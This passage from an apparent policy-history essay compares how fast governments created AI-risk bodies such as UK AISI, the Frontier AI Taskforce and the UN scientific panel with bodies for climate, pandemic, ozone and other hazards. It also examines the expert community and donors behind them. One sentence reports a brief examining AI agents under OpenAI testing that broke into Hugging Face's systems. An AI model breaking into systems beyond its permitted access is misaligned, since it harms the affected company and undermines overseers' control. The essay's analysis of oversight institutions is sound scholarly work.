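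The Hadley Centre is a better match for UK AISI than the Climate Change Committee is, because Parliament had to pass a law to create the committee, while ministers set up UK AISI without one. The committee advises the British government on legally binding emissions limits and reports to Parliament on progress. It dates from the Climate Change Act of 2008, 23 years after Villach, so comparing it with UK AISI would give AI a large lead.

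### Two international panels

AI got a permanent counterpart to the IPCC only after it had national institutes. In September 2024 governments agreed in principle to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025, 11 years after *Superintelligence*. The IPCC was created 9 years after the Charney report and 3 years after Villach, so climate change got its international panel sooner than AI did, contrary to the popular ranking.

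The two panels took the same time to meet once governments had decided to create them. Agrawala dates the WMO's decision on an intergovernmental mechanism to June 1987 (Skodvin puts it in May), and the IPCC held its first session 17 months later. The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026, also 17 months after the decision in principle. Choosing members took up part of that time. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for 40 places, according to the panel's *FAQ*, and the General Assembly made the appointments in February 2026.

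The AI panel then worked much faster. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, while the IPCC took 21 months to finish its first assessment. One reason is that the AI panel, unlike the IPCC, does not need governments to approve its findings. The IPCC also had a wider task. In its founding resolution, the WMO's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988), governments asked it to formulate "realistic response strategies" as well as assess the science. The AI panel reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy.

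Under the rules in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the AI panel looks more like the 1986 Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases than the IPCC. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. The Secretary-General must provide a secretariat from existing resources, and the resolution invites states, companies and foundations to contribute money. If the Advisory Group is the right match, the climate interval from Villach shrinks to one year.

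Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the UN involve governments deeply, as the IPCC does, and leave a faster report on advanced AI to a separate group led by scientists. They feared that a purely technical UN panel would say less about AI's risks than a specialised group could, and would lack the political acceptance that governments' participation brings. The UN chose a panel of individual experts instead, which was probably quicker to set up than a true copy of the IPCC would have been.

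Whether this panel counts as a dedicated body for AI risk is debatable. Its mandate covers the opportunities of AI as well as the dangers, and excludes military uses. This comparison excluded the British Taskforce of April 2023 because its mandate also covered the technology as a whole. But the panel's first thematic brief is about the danger that Wiener described. The brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examines how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It finds that stopping them does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. On a strict reading, the panel still does not count, and AI's interval for an international panel has not ended.

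The international AI report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley in November 2023 does not count as a body here, because its initial mandate was one year and Britain alone set its procedures. Counting it would make the AI interval 9 years, the same as from the Charney report to the IPCC. But it would also mean counting the expert panels on climate that the WMO convened in 1974 and 1975, both before the Charney report.

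### From the shock to the body

Intervals can also start at the event that made a risk prominent. For AI, this was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although it harmed no definable group and so does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. British ministers announced their taskforce 103 days later. By 7 September 2023, just over nine months after the release, the taskforce had become a body for the risks of frontier AI. UK AISI followed in the twelfth month after the release.

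Hansen's testimony of June 1988 is the nearest climate equivalent. The IPCC first met less than five months later, a shorter interval than AI's, but governments had agreed to create the panel a year before he spoke. The Hadley Centre is a fairer comparison because it came after the testimony, opening 23 months later.

For pandemics, the interval is shorter if emergency units count. Bird flu returned to Asia in 2003, and Congress created BARDA about three years later. The European Union set up HERA about twenty months after COVID-19 appeared, and the White House office opened after three and a half years. But the CDC's swine flu unit of 1976 was working within months of the first samples, and Britain had a Vaccine Taskforce within months of the first COVID-19 cases. Both units were created to get people vaccinated during an emergency, not to guard permanently against the next pandemic.

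AI was therefore the fastest of the three by this measure, excluding emergency units. The quickest lasting body for either of the other risks took about twice as long.

### Four other hazards

Climate change and pandemics may simply be slow cases, which would make any third risk look fast. Four other hazards provide a rough check.

| Hazard | Warning | Body | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | US Advisory Committee on Uranium, October 1939 | Under 3 months |
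| Recombinant DNA | Biologists' letter, September 1973 | US advisory committee, October 1974 | About 13 months |
| Ozone loss | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | US task force, January 1975 | 7 months |
| Ozone loss | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | UNEP committee, May 1977 | About 3 years |
| Asteroid impact | Paper on the dinosaurs' extinction, 1980 | NASA's Near-Earth Object Program Office, 1998 | 18 years |
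| Asteroid impact | Paper on the dinosaurs' extinction, 1980 | NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, 2016 | 36 years |

Chemists in Berlin reported in January 1939 that they had split uranium. By August the physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. An adviser delivered the letter on 11 October, and a government committee met ten days later.

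This was the quickest response in the table, but the committee's job was to find out whether America could use fission, not to protect people from it. Congress didn't create a civilian commission to control the technology until 1946, seven years after the letter. The interval here also depends on the start date. It is less than three months counting from the letter, but 25 years counting from H.G. Wells's 1914 novel, which described atomic bombs.

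Recombinant DNA is genetic material from different organisms that scientists have joined together. In the summer of 1973, biologists at a conference worried that putting such material into bacteria might create a dangerous microbe, and they published a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. In July 1974 a group under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, to set up an advisory committee. They got one in October. An advisory committee is the easiest kind of body to create, and the scientists giving the warning were also doing the experiments, so they could stop while the government set it up.

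Ozone resembles AI more closely, because officials had to act on a theory. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Seven months later, two American government councils formed a task force from the agencies concerned. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) estimated that the chemicals had so far removed between 0.5 and 1% of the ozone, perhaps as much as 2%. Ozone levels varied so much naturally that scientists could have attributed a fall to human activity with reasonable confidence only if it averaged 5 to 10% over several years. The task force still concluded that restrictions seemed necessary unless new evidence removed the concern.

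Manufacturers fought back with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The international response was still quick. Representatives of 32 countries adopted a research plan in March 1977, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*. UNEP (1981) dates its decision on a coordinating committee to 25 May 1977. The committee first met that November, according to the title of Munn (1978), *First Meeting of the UNEP Coordinating Committee on the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*.

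Neither body was a response to the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists did not report until 1985. The Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals, came in 1987, 13 years after the first paper. Counting instead from 1970, when the chemist Paul Crutzen warned that nitrogen compounds might deplete ozone, makes little difference, giving intervals of 5 years to the American task force and 7 to the UNEP committee.

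Agrawala thinks governments acted faster on ozone than on climate change mainly because of politics, since action on climate would affect entire economies. He thinks the scientific case on climate was probably at least as strong as the case on ozone in 1985, when governments signed their first ozone convention.

Asteroids were the slowest. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Like Arrhenius's discovery, theirs was about the distant past, and they didn't ask governments to act. In 1992, at the request of Congress, a NASA group proposed a systematic search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. NASA opened its first office for the subject in 1998, 4 years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter.

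AI's interval from an organised warning was 5 to 9 years, which is longer than the intervals for recombinant DNA and ozone and about the same as the 6 years for asteroids. Fission's was shorter still if a committee to explore a weapon counts. These are all famous cases, and a different set of hazards might give a different ranking, but they don't support the idea that AI's total interval was exceptionally short.

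One good objection to this comparison is that Bostrom was writing about machines that nobody could build, whereas in 1974 factories were already making chlorofluorocarbons by the hundreds of thousands of tons a year and biologists already knew how to join DNA. If the AI interval started with the first widely used chatbot instead of the first popular book, it would be about a year long, close to that for recombinant DNA. That seems a fair way to measure how fast governments react to a danger they can see, but a poor way to measure how fast they react to a warning, because it leaves out the years when they had been warned and did nothing.

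### The part that still needs explaining

Governments moved slowly for most of AI's nine-year interval. Officials in Washington and London had heard the warning by 2021, but neither government had founded a unit for AI risk. The response still looked slow in October 2022.

After that November, governments acted unusually fast, with no disaster to respond to and no international assessment to rely on. Within a year Britain had a working institute and the United States had announced one, and within two years Japan, Canada and South Korea had new ones as well. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the White House took more than three times as long to open its pandemic office in response as Britain took to open an AI institute after the release of a chatbot.

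## The shock of 2022–2023 and the experts who were ready for it

There are two main explanations for why governments moved so fast after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. One is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 let ministers see for themselves what AI could do. The other is that a small, well-funded community of experts had people and proposals ready. The first explains the timing much better than the second, but it doesn't explain why ministers chose, out of many options, to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

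### What ministers saw

British politicians had heard about AI risk well before 2022 and mostly set it aside. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed. As late as July 2022, ministers wanted regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount this history in *From Turing to Tomorrow* and call ChatGPT's release a watershed. They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so they had some reason to give the experts more of the credit.

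A politician didn't need an adviser to explain ChatGPT. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at the board game Go, but few ministers knew the game, and the program could do nothing else. Anyone could ask ChatGPT to draft a speech or a computer program, and 100 million people a month were using it by early 2023. Its broad abilities made it easier to believe that a later machine might match people at most mental work, but trying out a chatbot couldn't show whether that machine would also escape control.

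Governments' first reactions varied a good deal. British ministers wrote in March 2023 that it would be premature to regulate the models behind chatbots, and founded a taskforce mainly to spread their use. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy. In April, China's internet regulator drafted rules on what chatbots could generate. In June, the European Parliament added general-purpose systems to a law it was already debating. Each treated chatbots as a new case of something it already handled. None of these reactions involved testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so that idea probably came from elsewhere.

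### How the experts built a field

The fullest study of the experts is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They began their research in 2022 and argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Others were longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the distant future.

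Ahmed and colleagues looked at four activities, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, listed when it announced a talk on the work:

- **Career advice and web forums.** 80,000 Hours, a charity close to effective altruism, ranks problems by their importance, how tractable they are and how few people work on them. AI risk did well on the last of these. A student who had read *Superintelligence* could discuss it online, then use the charity's job board to find work at an AI company, a think tank or a government department.
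- **Forecasting.** Participants put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of human-level AI. This produced numbers on a subject that had few measurements.
- **Safety research.** Researchers often posted papers on the forums without waiting for peer review, and others built on them quickly.
- **Prize competitions.** A prize can attract outsiders to a problem, and whoever pays for it chooses the question and the judges.

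According to the study, these activities reinforced one another, and members who took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carried the community's ideas with them. Ahmed and colleagues also noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk that members would come to think alike, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that by building their own intellectual world, the researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

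Ahmed and colleagues use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas, who requires recognised competence, which many academics in 2022 would not have granted the AI safety community. Their study is also better evidence of how the field recruited people than of how it affected governments. They did not examine the rival AI ethics community in depth, which would have been a useful comparison because ethics researchers, who work on harms such as biased algorithms, also had proposals ready when ChatGPT came out. Britain even had a government centre for data ethics, but ministers gave the new work to a separate taskforce, so being ready was evidently not enough.

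### Money and fellowships

Much of the AI safety field's money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki quotes an unofficial estimate from the forum LessWrong that the funder gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, or 12% of all its grants. That total includes two years of grants after ChatGPT's release. Coefficient Giving still thinks the field has too little money and is looking for other donors.

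The larger grants show what the funder was trying to build. Most of the figures below come from Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and the exact sum for the Center for AI Safety is from Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
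| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 and 2021 | $97 million | Founding and running a technology think tank |
| First Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Salaries in government and think tanks |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5.16 million | General support |
| RAND, a large policy research institute | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
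| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |

The Center for AI Safety received its grant in the month of ChatGPT's release and published its one-sentence statement on extinction six months later.

Funding experts before a crisis was a deliberate strategy. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites a report that Ash Carter and others wrote about nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". That year the senators introduced a bill that Carter helped draft, and the resulting law paid for former Soviet states to dismantle their arsenals. In Kingdon's terms, a foundation had helped get a proposal to senators while the policy window was open.

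The Horizon Institute for Public Service did something similar for the AI network in Washington. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. By autumn 2023, Horizon was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators helping to lead the Senate's work on AI each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows had worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not select fellows for believing in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. He also said government ought to have enough experts of its own to make such schemes unnecessary.

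### Who advised and staffed the Taskforce

In Britain the experts joined the new body. Hogarth had signed the letter calling for a pause three months before he became chair. The Frontier AI Taskforce's September 2023 report named the seven members of its first advisory board. Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers, and three others held national security posts, including Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and the vice-chair, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was also helping Sunak prepare the summit.

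The AI safety field was more prominent among the researchers than on the board. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge, who works on alignment, helped plan the research. Other staff had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, which was also an official partner. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant from Sunak's private office who had run a COVID-19 strategy team.

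According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, Hogarth's second report described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the hardest part of the job, because companies offered so much more money and prestige. People who already feared a catastrophe had a reason to accept lower pay. Jade Leung, for example, took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the new institute's chief technology officer, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. The research team had tripled by the second report, and AISI had more than 30 technical researchers after its first year. Without the AI safety field, ministers would have struggled to staff a testing unit so quickly.

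The experts also gave the government a practical task in testing AI models. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), which reports a workshop discussion, attributes the community's policy success to proposals that officials could carry out and fit into existing rules. Its main example is the British institute's tests, but these came after ministers founded the institute and so cannot explain why they did. However, ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Taskforce had work to copy and extend.

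### Testing the explanations by timing

The AI safety community was organised by about 2015, but no government created a body for AI risk in the next seven years. *Activism by the AI Community* argued in January 2020 that AI researchers in general already had access to top political and corporate decision-makers. Organisation and access were therefore not enough to produce such a body without a shock.

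This test is weaker than it looks because the community had much less to offer in 2015. It had mathematical work on off switches and a thought experiment about paperclips. A minister who wanted a testing institute in 2016 would have found no general-purpose model worth testing and hardly anyone who knew how to test one. Both the technology and the experts' proposals improved between 2015 and 2022, so the wait cannot show how much each contributed.

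Funding was not rising steadily either. The FTX Future Fund, a second large source of grants, collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The community gained most of its influence just after losing this major donor. Earlier grants were still paying for people and projects, but the timing suggests that a shock explains this influence better than a surge in spending does.

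The experts' influence is hard to isolate even in the spring of 2023, when it should be easiest to see. Ministers started with a taskforce for adopting AI and had turned it towards safety by June, but in between GPT-4 appeared, the pause letter circulated, Hinton left Google, and Sunak met the heads of three AI companies. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, thought that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action, but the most vivid account of this has a problem with its dates.

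TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Punching Up's *The AI White Paper Explained* (2023), dated 27 May, places the meeting on the previous Wednesday, 24 May, but the Center for AI Safety published the statement six days later, on 30 May. Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have combined two memories. Either way, he was discussing the risks with the companies before the statement was published, so its publication cannot have started his interest.

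### Why Britain moved first

ChatGPT reached most countries at the same time, so it cannot explain why Britain was first. The size of the expert community can't either, because the United States had more of the companies, researchers and donors, as well as Horizon's fellows. Britain's lead was also smaller than people sometimes suggest. It was several months if counted from the Taskforce, but Sunak announced his institute only six days before the Americans announced theirs.

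Sunak's interest probably mattered a lot. He became prime minister five weeks before ChatGPT came out and already had many contacts in Silicon Valley. His government needed economic growth, and after Brexit it wanted an international role that did not depend on the EU. Leading on AI safety offered one, and in June 2023 he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credits him with attempting global leadership but acknowledges complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and focus on doom.

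In 2018 the same Lords committee that played down superintelligence had proposed a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI, to be held by the end of 2019. The company heads who visited Downing Street in May 2023 also argued that Britain could lead an international summit. As Kingdon's theory would predict, a proposal for a summit already existed, but it came from Parliament and had a different subject from the 2023 summit.

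Geography also helped. DeepMind had been in London since 2010, and its head, Demis Hassabis, had attended a meeting of the government's scientific advisers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Oxford and Cambridge had institutes working on catastrophic risks and could supply researchers at short notice. California had more such people, but they were a continent away from the officials who would have hired them.

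Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, writes that Sunak's view of AI has since softened considerably and quotes him as saying that the right thing is "not to regulate". But Sunak had already said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate. He seems to have wanted tests and a summit from the beginning, and a taskforce without legal powers suited him.

These factors are hard to separate because one country provides only one observation. If Liz Truss had remained prime minister, Britain would have had the same universities, company and chatbot. She might also have founded the institute, but little in the record suggests that she would have.

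### Institutes without a large local movement

Japan, South Korea and Kenya joined the international network of institutes in 2024, although they had much smaller AI safety communities than Britain or the United States. (Canada is a different case, since Bengio and Hinton both worked there.) So governments didn't need a large local community to adopt this kind of body, though such a community may have helped to invent it.

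After Sunak announced an "AI Safety Institute", several governments used the same name for their own institutes, which suggests that they were following Britain rather than responding independently to ChatGPT. They had also met at Bletchley, so they probably knew about the British plan. The experts may have influenced Japan and South Korea indirectly, by shaping the institution that those countries copied.

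Governments also had their own reasons to want an institute. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, written after Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos, observes that governments do not want to rely on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. The first institutes opened long before Mythos, so it cannot explain their founding, but governments may well have had the same wish in 2024 to know what foreign companies' models can do.

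### Climate scientists and virologists

*Activism by the AI Community* borrows a list of conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, and the list helps to compare the three groups of experts. Epistemic communities persuade governments more easily when an issue is uncertain and prominent, when they have access to decision-makers, and when the policy field is coherent. They also do better when they arrive early or during a technical stage of policymaking, and when they are more credible and united than their rivals.

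The scientists at Villach in 1985 were more united than the AI experts and had better evidence, and Tolba gave them access to governments. Governments agreed to create the IPCC before Hansen's testimony provided a trigger that the public could see. Experts can therefore manage without such a shock if governments accept their evidence and someone powerful takes up their case.

Climate scientists had substantial funding too. By 1984 the American carbon dioxide programme was spending over $20 million a year, or roughly $60 million in 2023 prices. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, estimated at $336 million in total, averaged about $42 million a year. But the climate money came from government agencies and paid for research. Private money for persuading governments was scarcer, and the best-known example is a foundation grant for the two workshops of 1987. A philanthropist can pay for both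 research and a fellow in a senator's office, but a federal research programme could hardly have paid for the fellow.

*Emerging Infections* (1992) came from virologists with great prestige and a direct route into government through the Institute of Medicine. AIDS had already shown that a new virus could spread around the world, but it was no longer news, and the diseases that frightened governments into building new preparedness bodies came later. Committees like the one that wrote the report normally disband when they finish, and the virologists had no equivalent of 80,000 Hours or Horizon to move young people into policy jobs. Even after H5N1 returned in 2003, Congress took about three years to create BARDA.

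The AI community in 2023 had weaker evidence than the climate scientists and less scientific standing than the virologists, but it had flexible funding, a network of people ready to change jobs, and a shock that came when it was prepared. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers in June 2023 as in "a state of panic" and only beginning to consider how to respond. Experts with a plan are unusually valuable at such a moment, whether or not the plan is good.

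### The case against the donors

Some critics object that wealthy donors decided which experts would be available, and that governments mistook those experts' views for the scientific consensus. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that attention to speculative dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also feared that licences for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who helped to write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that Congress might pay attention to AI only once. If so, time spent on extinction would leave less time for harms that people were already suffering.

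The Citizens, a British campaign group, made similar charges about the Taskforce. It found that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy. Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, where he then worked. Hassabis had invested in Clifford's company, and Google had given about $10 million to Bengio's research institute. Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* and reported that Britain's technology department did not answer questions about how it handled conflicts of interest.

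These connections deserved disclosure, but they do not all support the same conclusion. The Citizens argues that big technology companies gain when governments worry about distant dangers instead of present ones. That may be true, but a grant from Google is an odd explanation for Bengio's warnings about products Google was building. The grants to Krueger need not have shaped his views either, since a funder worried about AI would naturally support researchers who already shared the worry. Three of the seven advisers held national security posts, which are hard to explain by links to effective altruism or Google.

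Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the funder or its grantees, and said that many of the AI policy groups it supported did not share its concern about catastrophe. The more important reply is that leading scientists shared that concern. According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton, who had quit Google, was then the most cited researcher in computer science. Frazier adds that some of the people raising the alarm were building AI themselves and had the most to lose from strict rules.

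The reply shows that some people whom donors didn't pay shared the concern, but not that the concern was right. Other eminent researchers disagreed, and Hinton himself has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament. Even if Hinton was sincere and correct, the critics could still be right that ministers acted quickly only because donors had paid for the people who knew what to do next.

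Events in Washington are some evidence against the strongest version of the critics' case. Donors had spent heavily there, and Jeff Alstott of RAND said he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff in 2023. No licensing scheme became law in that Congress, and the American institute opened later than the British one, with about a tenth of the money. But the network also reached the executive branch, which created the institute. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, and Alstott had worked there too. Donors clearly bought access, but it is harder to see how that access affected the decision to create the institute.

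Better evidence would come from comparing AI scientists who took the donors' money with equally qualified ones who did not. If the unfunded scientists were just as worried in early 2023, the donors probably amplified an existing concern, but the critics would have a stronger case if those scientists were much less worried. Somebody outside the network would have to run the survey, with records of what people thought before ChatGPT.

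The most useful evidence would be the advice Sunak received between March and June 2023. Drafts and minutes could show who first proposed turning the Taskforce towards safety, whether officials considered other experts' proposals, and how much ministers had already decided after trying the chatbots. British government papers normally go to the National Archives within 20 years, so historians may have to wait until about 2043.

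## Low cost, borrowed designs and little opposition

ChatGPT gave ministers a reason to act in 2023, and the AI safety community gave them people and a plan. Ministers also met few obstacles, because a testing unit was cheap, its design could be copied from elsewhere, and the companies whose models it would test supported it. But climate change and pandemic preparedness had some of the same advantages, so each advantage explains less than it seems to about why governments acted quickly on AI.

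### The price of a taskforce

Ministers needed only a budget line and a decision to create the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes the money as start-up funding, on top of about £900 million already promised for computing power. The Taskforce was part of DSIT, whose top civil servant accounted for its spending under the usual Treasury controls. Parliament did not have to pass a law, and no company had to do anything. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

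Cutting emissions costs far more. According to a study that an American industry group commissioned and released in July 1989, a 20% cut in carbon emissions by 2000 would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. During the treaty negotiations that began in 1991, the group put the loss from cutting emissions at up to 2.4% of national income. Brulle (2022) argues in *Advocating inaction* that such industry studies exaggerated the costs and played down the benefits. The Taskforce's £100 million was about 0.004% of Britain's national income in 2023. Even if the industry's figure was ten times too high, cutting emissions would have cost more than sixty times as much as the Taskforce, relative to the size of the economy.

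But that comparison is between a research unit and a policy. The IPCC is a better match for the Taskforce, and it was also cheap and regulated nobody. According to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, the panel runs on about $9 million a year in voluntary contributions from governments. At that rate, the Taskforce's initial funding would cover about fourteen years of the IPCC's budget. Accounts from the IPCC (2025) show that Canada gave a total of about 3.3 million Swiss francs over the panel's first 21 years. These figures exclude the work of the scientists who write the reports, who are volunteers, and the support staff and meetings that governments pay for separately. Still, it is hard to believe that cost delayed the panel's creation until 1988.

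Pandemics are also a problem for the cost explanation. OPPR had about twenty staff at most, yet it opened 31 years after *Emerging Infections*.

The argument is stronger if it includes what governments expect a body to lead to. A climate panel might lead to an energy treaty, which would be very expensive. But this fear seems to have helped the IPCC, because American agencies that opposed a costly convention could still accept a scientific assessment. The high cost of cutting emissions therefore affected what kind of body governments created, and may have led them to create it sooner.

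How quickly a body starts work seems to depend more on whether it needs a law than on what it costs. Congress had to legislate for BARDA and OPPR, as Parliament did for the Climate Change Committee. The CDC's swine flu unit, Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and the AI Taskforce needed no new law, and each was at work within months of the decision to create it. This is partly because governments tend to legislate for bodies that will spend large sums or constrain ministers. But a minister who wants a body quickly also has good reason to choose one that needs no law.

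### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

In April and June 2023, British ministers said they were modelling the AI Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. In June the UK government promised the AI Taskforce the same "agility and delegated authority", so that its chair could make decisions quickly.

Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, attribute the vaccine unit's success to several features. It had measurable aims, such as the number of doses delivered by a given date. It could act across several departments, with a protected budget and fast approval from ministers. It was also allowed to take risks like a venture capital firm, spending money before it knew which vaccines would work.

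When they set up the AI Taskforce, ministers seem to have borrowed the vaccine unit's style and reputation more than its powers. Like the vaccine unit under the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, the taskforce had an investor as its chair and direct access to the prime minister. Its director had also worked on the COVID-19 response. But it was subject to ordinary Treasury controls, and it had no measure of progress comparable to vaccine doses, because nobody had agreed on how to measure the safety of an AI model.

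Even so, the model probably saved time, because officials who had watched an outsider run an urgent project from inside government three years earlier needed little persuading that it could be done again. The Centre for Future Generations thinks lessons from the pandemic helped Britain staff and run its institute more flexibly than usual.

Britain used the same model again on 24 July 2026, when Andy Burnham's government announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, who helped set up the Vaccine Taskforce when he was chief scientific adviser. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says that the Vaccine Taskforce showed what an empowered team answering to the prime minister could achieve. Coleman and Lawrence report that Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 Taskforce, will head the new one.

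The new taskforce is mainly meant to carry out the government's AI strategy, which includes economic growth and wider use of AI in public services. Like the Taskforce of April 2023, it is therefore not a dedicated body for AI risk, although UK AISI will move into the same central office. Britain has used this design first to buy vaccines, then to spread the use of AI, then to test AI, and now to spread its use again, so the design does not determine a unit's purpose.

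Borrowing a design may not make a unit effective. Coleman and Lawrence want the new taskforce to have power over departments that hold up its work, and they point out that the vaccine unit got its powers in a crisis. A government can copy a unit's structure at any time, but it is much harder to make every other department willing to give way.

### An IPCC for AI

The other popular model was the IPCC. In the nine days from 19 to 27 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, at least four separate appeals mentioned it:

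- Suleyman and Schmidt (2023), in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt had run Google.
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that oversight of the industry could start with a body similar to the IPCC. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reported his warning that the world could not afford to delay its response.
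- Sunak said that governments should take inspiration from the IPCC and proposed a global panel of experts to report on the science of AI.
- Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, set out design principles for such a panel. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny of RAND.

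Hirdaramani, in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit*, describes the scientific report that the summit commissioned, under Yoshua Bengio, as modelled on the IPCC's reports.

These proposals borrowed the IPCC's function more than its design. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted scientists to run their panel instead of "political appointees or diplomats", and thought it would be cheap, impartial and independent. The IPCC is cheap, but its members are governments. Skodvin calls this choice new and risky, because no earlier scientific assessment on that scale had involved policymakers so closely. Government membership also had an advantage that an independent panel might lack. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, thought that taking part in the IPCC had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate.

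The evidence is mixed on whether borrowing a design saved time. Bengio's group took much less time to publish an interim report than the IPCC took to finish its first assessment. But the UN's AI panel took at least as long as the IPCC to hold its first meeting, even though the IPCC had much less to copy. Even with a design to borrow, governments still have to argue about who will sit on a panel.

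Climate and pandemic bodies also had models. The IPCC took its form partly from the panel for a weather experiment, and the European Union based HERA on BARDA, but only after COVID-19. The IPCC had existed for 35 years before Sunak proposed a version for AI. Governments can copy designs made for earlier risks, but only once somebody in power wants to.

### Companies that welcomed testing

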